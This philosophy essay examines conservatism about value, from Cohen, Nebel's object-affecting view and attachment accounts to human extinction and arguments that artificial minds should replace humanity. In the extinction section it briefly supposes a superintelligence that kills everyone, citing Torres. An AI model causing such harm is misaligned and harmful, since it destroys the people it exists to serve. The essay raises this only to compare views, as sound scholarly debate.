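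Chalk drawings on the pavement seem to be valuable things that we have no reason to preserve forever, even if we could. We may still be sorry when the rain washes them away. Maybe making a drawing permanent would lower its value, because part of its charm is that it will not last. But if that is why we let it go, we are putting the drawing's value ahead of the drawing, which Cohen told us not to do. And Nebel thinks we would have no reason to make the drawing permanent even if this left its value unchanged.

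Sensory pleasure is another counterexample, and I think most readers will find it the clearest. A pleasant sensation is good independently of its consequences, but nobody has reason to prolong it when a slightly more pleasant one could replace it. Nebel limits the point to purely sensory pleasures. A parent should not welcome an abrupt end to her delight in her child's achievements, even if she would then take greater delight in a meal.

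Nebel's last problem concerns things we have lost but could restore. Suppose scholars find what looks like the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, but Averroes wrote it. Nebel thinks we would have reason to destroy the counterfeit if that would bring back Aristotle's book. Or suppose All Souls takes outside money, admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, and its fellows can still reverse all this. Cohen would surely want them to. Yet existential conservatism supports preserving the changed college, provided it still has some noninstrumental value, and gives no reason to restore the old one.

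These examples could be better chosen because, as Quigley objects, the replacements are plausibly worse than the originals, in which case anyone who cares about value would want the originals back. To test conservatism, the new All Souls would have to be at least as good as the old one. The problem is real, though, and Quigley reports that Cohen accepted that his view favours keeping the replacement and thought this a shortcoming.

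### Scheffler's attitudinal conservatism

Scheffler thinks valuing something involves believing it valuable, being attached to it, being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, and seeing oneself as having reasons to treat it in certain ways, including reasons to preserve it. If we value something worth valuing, we do have these reasons, so we have reason to preserve it even when we could replace it with something of equal or greater value. Nebel calls this view *attitudinal conservatism*.

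The view favours existing things because, according to Scheffler, attachment requires acquaintance, and we cannot be acquainted with what does not yet exist. We may be sure we would love the replacement just as much, but we cannot value it yet.

This deals fairly well with the earlier problems. We regret losing things because we were attached to them. We value a chalk drawing partly because it will fade, so valuing it does not commit us to keeping it forever. We want pleasant sensations without being attached to any one of them. After a loss, we may stay attached to the original for some time before we grow attached to its replacement.

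Nebel finds attitudinal conservatism more plausible than Cohen's view, but he thinks it leaves out too much. He does not value opera, Christianity, Slavic literature or your children, yet he has some reason to preserve them. He argues that the harm their loss would do to people who value them cannot fully explain this reason. In his example, you lose something you value, come to value its replacement even more, and end up very slightly better off overall. Nebel thinks he should still prevent the loss if he easily can, even though it would not harm you overall.

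We would have reason to save a great artwork or an ecosystem even if no one had ever appreciated it. Other things, such as distant planets or wilderness that no human has touched, are too remote for us to know firsthand. Nebel thinks we should not let these be destroyed, even to make way for more beautiful ones.

The acquaintance requirement also makes it hard to explain why people value features of their heritage that disappeared before they were born. If they are really attached to a thought of the past, it is hard to see why thoughts of the future should not count equally. We would then have the same kind of reason to create a new thing as to restore an old one, and the bias toward what already exists would be gone.

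### Object-affecting conservatism

For his own proposal, Nebel goes back to Cohen's complaint about containers. On a view he attributes to G. E. Moore, goodness is like mass. If we replace one object of 3 grams with another, no mass is lost, and if we replace one good thing with an equally good one, no goodness is lost. Nebel thinks this is a mistake about what value is, and puts two other kinds of value in its place. His argument has five steps:

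1. Some things have *status-value*, which means that they are worth caring about for their own sakes. People are the clearest case. Status-value is a standing, like the dignity that Kantians ascribe to persons, and not a quantity for us to increase.
2. Some things have a good of their own, in that events can be better or worse *for them*.
3. If a thing has status-value, we have reason to want things to go better for it rather than worse.
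4. It is often better for an existing thing to continue than to end. When that is so, we have reason to preserve it.
5. It cannot be better for a thing to come into existence than never to exist. So our concern for the good of such things gives us no reason to create more of them.

Nebel calls the resulting view *object-affecting conservatism*. On this view, if survival is good for a thing with status-value, that gives us reason to preserve it, even if we could replace it with something no less worth caring about. The first step is close to Bader's suggestion that existing things have a status we should respect.

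The bias toward existing things comes from the last two steps together. Many philosophers accept the fifth step because they think that if a person had never existed, that would have been worse for nobody. Nebel has criticized this reasoning elsewhere, though he has also offered a different view with the same conclusion.

Nebel argues that the fifth step still allows going on living to be better for someone, even if existing cannot be better for her than not existing. On his account, the badness of death depends on comparing two possible lives, a longer one and a shorter one. Both would be hers, so one can be better for her than the other.

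### A person, a friendship and a sculpture

The argument works best for people. Suppose we could painlessly kill a woman with a good life and create somebody slightly happier. Her death would be bad for her. If we leave her alone, the happier person never exists, which is bad for no one. So our concern for what is good for people gives us a reason not to replace her, and no reason to do it.

Nebel says that breaking a promise to a friend is bad for the friendship, and that ending the friendship is worse for it. A friendship extends through time as a life does, and may be better if it is longer. But a sceptic will suspect that these acts seem bad only because of the friends' own interests. We can test this with a friendship that both friends would be slightly better off leaving. If it has status-value and would benefit from continuing, Nebel's view implies that they have some reason to stay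 in it for the friendship's sake. Some readers will accept this, but I doubt that it is as obvious as the reason not to kill the woman.

The sculpture is harder still. Chipping pieces off it seems bad for it, and grinding it up for its material seems worse. But we also say that oil is good for a lawnmower, and nobody thinks we should care about lawnmowers for their own sakes. So a sculpture must also have status-value, and anyone who thinks sculptures matter only because people enjoy them will deny that it does.

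Nebel describes several views about which things have a good of their own. The narrowest includes only people and other sentient beings. Richard Kraut's view adds plants, artifacts and purposeful activities. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that things can be good for any inanimate object, though human wants determine what is good for objects that are not artifacts. Nebel prefers the broader views but does not insist on them.

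This matters for Nebel's argument against Scheffler. He objects that attitudinal conservatism gives no reason to preserve a distant planet, but his own view gives one only if the planet has a good. Sentience, health and purpose can't supply that good. If human wants determine it, it is unclear what could make preservation good for a planet that no one has ever thought about. Nebel also mentions the possibility that things can be good for members of a natural kind by making them better specimens, but this is a weak basis for a duty to planets.

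The proposal better handles the problems that Cohen's view faces. We should regret the loss of a thing with status-value because the loss is bad for that thing, and a replacement doesn't make up for that. It may be bad for a chalk drawing to be erased before the artist meant it to fade, but not good for it to last forever. Pleasure has no status-value, since we care about it for the sake of the person who feels it. Nebel admits that the implications for restoration are complicated. We may have reason to bring back the original if that would be good for it, and also some reason not to destroy the replacement.

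Nebel offers the principle only as a sufficient condition for having a reason to preserve something. Attitudinal conservatism might also be true and cover the cases his principle doesn't, or perhaps nothing justifies our conservative feelings about things that lack a good of their own. He also allows that his principle may be false: "I do not insist that it is true."

### Do Cohen's cases need a conservative principle?

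A consequentialist can reply to all three conservatives that old things are often more valuable than their replacements. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that history can add to a thing's value. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation is ordinary apart from its past. The traditions of All Souls may be valuable for their own sake as well as good for morale. If so, anyone who adds up all the value will often keep the old thing.

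We could try to block this reply by stipulating that an old building and its modern replacement are equally valuable. If it still seems worse to demolish the old one than to forgo the new one, that seems to support Cohen. But Sass notes that the consequentialist can question the stipulation, since people who favour the old building may still be judging it more valuable. Sass thinks conservatives can answer that respect for a shared heritage can make our reasons to preserve historic things stronger than we would expect from the amount of their value.

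David O'Brien, in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, also argues that many distinct kinds of value can explain Cohen's cases, and he offers a purer case, Mirrored Histories, which Quigley describes. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed until it ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the other, the same thing begins to exist at that moment and lasts forever. Past and future are both endless, so the thing exists for equally long in both histories, but only the first contains its destruction. To exclude self-interest, we can suppose that the person choosing will coexist with the thing for her whole life either way. If the second history still seems preferable, existential conservatism has some support that does not depend on other kinds of value.

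Quigley grants that the case isolates the right intuition but doubts that the intuition is strong. Cohen said that every sane person has the conservative disposition to some degree, but someone who thought the two histories equally good would not seem insane to us. This seems right to me, and it suggests that much of the force of Cohen's examples comes from the history and attachments that O'Brien removes.

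### Quigley's alternative: attachment

Quigley therefore makes attachment central. We grow familiar with things by living with them, and then it hurts to lose them, which gives us a reason to favour a thing that someone is attached to over a thing that nobody is attached to. His view is close to Scheffler's, but he replaces acquaintance with familiarity, which comes in degrees and can outlast its object. A person can remain intimately familiar with her childhood home after it is demolished. It makes sense for her to want it back, and for that wish to fade over time.

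He also drops Scheffler's requirement that the thing be valuable, or at least that we believe it is. Cohen's attachment to his eraser works the same way as an attachment to a fine painting. He accepts too that we can be attached to things that have never existed, a consequence Nebel thought very awkward. If a man has spent years designing his dream home, it seems better to build him that house than a slightly better one he has never imagined. On this account, conservatives usually favour existing things because those are the things we know best.

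Explaining the disposition does not justify it. If attachments make us pass up better things, perhaps we should train ourselves out of them. Quigley responds by appealing to Cohen's third ground. A person who was always ready to trade her spouse or her home for a better one would never be content, so a moderate disposition to accept what we have makes life go better. The disposition works best when we don't compare what we have with the alternatives at all. This justification is compatible with maximizing value, since it includes contentment and the pain of loss among the things that matter.

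Quigley therefore treats Cohen's three grounds as parts of one argument, and rejects two of the three views in Nebel's classification as accounts of the ordinary disposition. He has three main criticisms of object-affecting conservatism:

- The idea that objects have status-value is abstract and controversial. Most people have the conservative disposition, yet they happily eat factory-farmed pigs, whose claim to status-value is much more secure than a painting's.
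- If we have reason to protect remote planets, that is no part of the everyday attitude Cohen described. We could simply say that the planets have moral claims, without calling this conservatism.
- The view gives no clear preference for restoring a lost original over keeping an equally good replacement. The harm to the original has already happened, and the replacement would presumably have status-value too.

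The last criticism seems strongest to me, because Nebel himself made restoration a test. But Quigley deals too quickly with things that only other people value. He is convinced that we should preserve them to avoid harming those people, and doesn't address Nebel's case in which the loss leaves its victim slightly better off.

The choice between these accounts affects which instances of status quo bias are rational. Attachment can justify people who would not give up an ordinary mug or the old Coca-Cola, neither of which is plausibly worth caring about for its own sake. It can't justify the choices of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students, who had no time to grow attached to a car that existed only in a questionnaire. It also makes the reason to preserve a thing depend on who is attached to it, whereas Nebel wanted a reason that comes from the thing itself. If the reason depends on attachment,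 a neighbour who doesn't care about an old painting has reason to save it only for other people's sake.

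## What does the view imply for existing people and the future of humanity?

Nebel does not discuss human extinction, the far future or artificial intelligence in the 2022 paper where he proposes object-affecting conservatism. In his 2015 paper he defends status quo bias but does not give an account of what we owe the future. We therefore have to work out for ourselves what his view implies on these subjects. Two of his papers from 2019 help, because he considers there whether adding a person to the world can be good for that person.

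### Existing people and possible people

Nebel's objection to replacing one person with a happier one depends on the premise that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. If that premise is false, killing a woman with twenty good years left in order to create a baby with eighty would deprive one person of twenty good years and give another eighty. The baby's interests would count in the same way as the woman's, and the bias toward existing people would be gone.

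Nebel's two papers pull in different directions on this premise. Nebel, in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, gives a new argument for what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The argument starts from the prospects of a single possible person. With invented numbers, it goes roughly like this:

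- **Prospect A:** she has a 1% chance of a life worth 100, and otherwise never exists.
- **Prospect A+:** she has the same 1% chance, and otherwise has a life worth 1.
- **Prospect Z:** she is certain to have a life worth 3.

A+ seems better for her than A, since it only adds chances of a life worth living. Z seems better for her than A+, which is worth about 2 on average. So Z seems better for her than A. Suppose a million possible people face these prospects, and exactly 10,000 of them will exist under A. If Z is better for each of them, it seems better overall, even though it contains a million people with poor lives while A contains 10,000 with excellent ones.

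An object-affecting conservative should reject the step from A to A+. If existing can't be better for someone than never existing, it is hard to see how extra chances of existing could benefit her. Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, calls the principle behind this step the most controversial premise of Nebel's argument. But he also offers an argument that doesn't use it, so rejecting the step may not be enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Nebel seems torn, because in a note to his 2022 paper he refers back to the paradox and says that some of our deepest moral convictions might reveal that we do regard people as vessels of value.

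In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel (2019) explores a view that fits his conservatism much better. On this view, a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a good life is incommensurable with never existing, meaning that neither is better for the person and they are not equally good.

Nebel explains how this could be true by analogy with conditional desires. Someone who wants to scratch her nose if it itches would rather have no itch than an itch she can't scratch, but she need not prefer an itch she can scratch to no itch at all. Nebel suggests that everything good for a person is similarly good only on some condition that requires her to exist. If she never exists, the condition does not hold. A miserable life frustrates these conditional goods, which is worse than never existing. A good life satisfies them, but that is no better for her than if the condition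 had never held.

This account gives conservatism the premise it needs, but it also implies weaker protection for the very young. In Nebel's example, an asteroid may kill everyone tomorrow. Ziggy has just been conceived and Addie is twenty, and both would otherwise live happily to eighty. Many people think death would be worse for Addie, although Ziggy would lose twenty more years. Nebel's explanation is that most of what would make Ziggy's life good depends on desires and capacities he does not yet have. If we should preserve a person because survival is good for her, we seem to have less reason to preserve Ziggy than Addie, even though both already exist.

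### Does the asymmetry imply that humanity should end?

Any long human future will contain some miserable lives. If those lives are worse for the people who live them, and the good lives are better for nobody, then continuing humanity seems to be worse for some and better for no one. Nebel considers this objection in the case of an act that would create many happy people and one unhappy person. He replies that it relies on the false rule that an option is worse or wrong if some alternative is better for someone and worse for no one.

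He shows this with an abstract example, which we can fill in with three possible people:

| Option | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good life | better life | never exists |
| B | better life | never exists | good life |
| C | never exists | good life | better life |

B is better than A for Ann. It is worse for nobody, because never existing is neither better nor worse than a good life. Likewise, C is better than B for Cal and worse for nobody, and A is better than C for Ben and worse for nobody. The rule would therefore forbid all three options, even if no others were available.

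The view defeats one argument for ending humanity but gives us no reason to continue it. A conservative who wants such a reason has to look beyond the good of individual people. Nebel leaves a complete theory for another occasion.

### Humanity as a thing to preserve

Humanity could die out without anyone dying early, if everyone chose to have no children and the last generation lived out their lives in comfort. If only individual people have status-value, object-affecting conservatism gives us no objection to this. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly. The key difference seems to be that others will survive them. Some philosophers say this matters because of the number of good lives still to come, and others because of the value of conserving humanity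 itself.

Johann Frick defends the second explanation in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He argues that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to try to sustain humanity. We would then have a reason to create another generation even if its members do not benefit from existing. This reason also depends much less on the number of people than a reason to add good lives does, because humanity survives whether it has ten billion members or a hundred billion.

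Nebel could accept something similar if humanity has status-value and a good of its own. He is inclined to say this of friendships and ecosystems, so it would not be strange to include humanity. But it is unclear what humanity is. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’* (2024), doubts that most people, when pressed, think of it as simply all living humans. They seem to have in mind something more like a corporate entity, independent of its parts. She notes that Frick leaves open what humanity's survival means. The answer matters because the species could survive as a few thousand people who remember nothing of its past, and much of human civilization could perhaps survive without the species.

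Humanity may also have a proper end. Nebel says that cutting a conversation short may be bad for it, but that we may have no reason to prolong it beyond its proper end. If humanity is like a conversation, at some point it might no longer be good for humanity to continue.

Samuel Scheffler instead starts from what people already value. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he describes a doomsday scenario in which you live a normal life but know that everyone else will die soon after you do. He thinks this prospect would threaten, far more than the prospect of our own deaths does, our ability to treat other things as mattering. In this specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

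In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that our reasons to care about the future come largely from our existing attachments, such as love of humanity and the wish that what we value should last, and need not come from a duty to produce as much well-being as possible. He therefore doesn't have to say whether creating people benefits them. But if these reasons depend on our attachments, a generation that had stopped caring about humanity would no longer have those reasons, though it would still have Frick's.

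Handfield also thinks the most important reasons to prolong the species come from particular attachments and projects, though he means those of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour ending the species, which would leave our descendants with a possibly tragic conflict between the two kinds of reasons.

These views differ on how bad extinction caused by AI would be. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes three positions. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is also bad, and on pro-extinctionist views, it would be better than our survival. If only individuals have status-value, object-affecting conservatism on its own fits an equivalence view. A superintelligence that killed everyone would do terrible harm to each victim,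 but the loss of humanity would not make the outcome any worse. If humanity also has status-value, its loss would be bad in addition to the harm to each victim.

### When does a thing begin to count?

Cohen's phrase "retaining what is of value" most naturally covers things that exist when we choose. A conservative could also protect things that will exist regardless of what we choose. Suppose settlers will found a city in 2100 whatever we do, and we can sign a binding contract today to have it demolished in 2150 and replaced with a slightly better one. If conservatism covers only what exists now, it gives us no reason to refuse, although the city's residents will later have reason to wish we had refused. If it also covers things that will exist regardless, we have a reason now not to sign.

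The wider principle seems to fit Nebel's view. He restricts existential conservatism to "an existing thing", but his statement of object-affecting conservatism has no such restriction. The wider principle is also plausible for people. A child who will be born next year whatever we do will have a good of her own, and we should not set a trap that will kill her at thirty.

Even the wider principle protects few people in the distant future, because most large decisions affect who will be born. A change in energy policy, for example, affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. Who exists in 2200 therefore depends on our choices, and object-affecting conservatism gives us no reason, for those people's own sakes, to bring about a happier population instead of a less happy one. Humanity already exists, so either version of the principle could protect it. Unless we add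 a separate principle about future well-being, conservative concern for the distant future has to be based mainly on the value of humanity and other long-lasting things.

### Should better successors replace us?

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* accepts such a principle and draws a radical conclusion from it. Shiller argues that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. Most people already think it is wrong to worsen the climate for our own gain, even though many of the people who will suffer would not otherwise exist. Shiller sees no good reason to accept this but deny that we should also choose better lives for whoever comes next.

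He then assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait we like, without our vices or our ageing bodies. He thinks that once such creatures could have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final one would have its artificial descendants for company. Shiller calls this the good and decent thing to do, without claiming it is a moral obligation.

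Nobody has to die early on this plan, so Nebel's reason not to kill existing people does not count against it. He could deny that the artificial creatures would benefit from existing, but Shiller does not rely on the claim that they would. If Nebel denied that we should choose better lives for whoever comes next, he would need another explanation of why ruining the climate is wrong. The better conservative reply is that we have reason to preserve humanity.

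Shiller considers whether anything valuable in us is irreplaceable. The only obvious candidate he finds is our naturalness, and he thinks it ad hoc to treat this as a chief virtue. Cohen's kind of conservative doesn't need to find an irreplaceable quality, just as someone can keep an old statue without claiming that it has a quality the better statue would lack. Shiller adds that even if we should preserve the species, a token number of humans would be enough. This is a serious problem for anyone who values humanity only as a species, but a less serious one for someone who values its many cultures and institutions.

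Shiller also warns that attachment to our own kind leads to familiar biases about sex and race. Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu answer a similar charge in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016). They follow Thomas Hurka, who bases partiality on a shared history and the good it has produced. On this view, neither the evil history shared by former SS comrades nor the good qualities of a clone of a man's wife, who has no history with him, justifies partiality. Human beings share the history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons, and they have produced science, art and much welfare. Kahane and colleagues think we could permissibly save humanity rather than a more valuable alien civilization, "at least up to a point", and that we could also refuse to replace ourselves with superior posthumans.

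This answers the charge of prejudice fairly well, but it gives a different kind of reason from Nebel's, one for humans to favour humans, which an alien would not share. It also allows gradual change. Kahane and colleagues compare humanity to someone who remains the same person through overlapping memories, even if she has no direct memory of her earliest years. Shiller's replacement could be gradual too. If artificial children grew up among us and continued our sciences and traditions, it is not obvious that our shared history would end.

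Scheffler's argument has a similar gap. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that continue after we die. If we need someone to carry on our projects, artificial successors might do it.

### Changing people to preserve their way of life

In an earlier paper, John Danaher used Cohen's principle to defend changing human beings. Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, wants to preserve the values behind our present way of life, and argues that automation and AI threaten three of them:

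- **Work.** A surgeon loses a source of meaning when a hospital replaces her with a more precise robot. Drugs that steady her hands and reduce her fatigue might have kept her competitive.
- **Legitimate government.** Citizens may end up deferring to algorithms that nobody understands. Cognitive enhancement, with education, could help them to follow and challenge the decisions.
- **Personal achievement.** People achieve less when machines do things for them. Enhancement could make them less dependent on the machines.

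Danaher admits that a conservative would ideally resist both the machines and the enhancements, but he doubts that this is feasible. He also considers the objection that automation may advance faster than enhancement, and replies that the greater threat strengthens the case for prioritizing enhancement. This reply is weak because, if enhancement cannot catch up, a conservative might do better to pursue laws that reserve certain jobs and decisions for humans instead. The rapid progress of general-purpose AI since Danaher wrote has made the objection stronger.

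Enhancement may also damage what it is supposed to protect. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies discusses Nicholas Agar's fear that radically enhanced couples would lose the interests that hold them together. Davies thinks Agar exaggerates, since a music lover who outgrew Bach would probably still love music. But he grants that people who value their relationships have reason to hesitate before enhancing themselves.

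### How large a gain would justify replacement?

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity is worth 100 and that a conservative adds 50 because it exists, for a total of 150. A successor worth 140 should not replace it, but one worth 1,000,000 should. If the conservative goes by expected value, she should even accept a gamble that is certain to end humanity and has one chance in 6,000 of producing the more valuable successor, because the gamble is worth about 167, which is more than 150.

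She could resist this result by raising the extra weight above 999,900, but a still better successor would bring the result back. A weight that large would also outweigh almost everything else she cares about. Davies notes that Cohen did not intend an absolute prohibition on destroying valuable things.

She could instead deny that a successor's value can be so large. If additional good lives add less and less value, the total might never exceed 150. But conservatism does not support this general claim about value, and the claim implies that beyond some point even billions more good lives would hardly matter.

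The reply closest to Nebel's view is to deny that the 1,000,000 gives us a reason of the relevant kind. The people who would receive it do not yet exist, and Nebel denies that value is an impersonal quantity for us to increase. However, object-affecting conservatism alone does not support this reply, because it does not rule out other reasons to create people. Another drawback of the reply is that we would have no reason to create the successors for their own sakes even if they could live on an empty planet and displace nobody.

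Finally, she could treat humanity's claim as a limit on what we may do for the sake of greater value, or as a permission to favour our own, rather than as a weight to add to the total. Parents do not calculate how much better a stranger's child would have to be before they should give up their own. Kahane and colleagues also compare humanity to a family, but they allow partiality only up to a point, which they do not specify.
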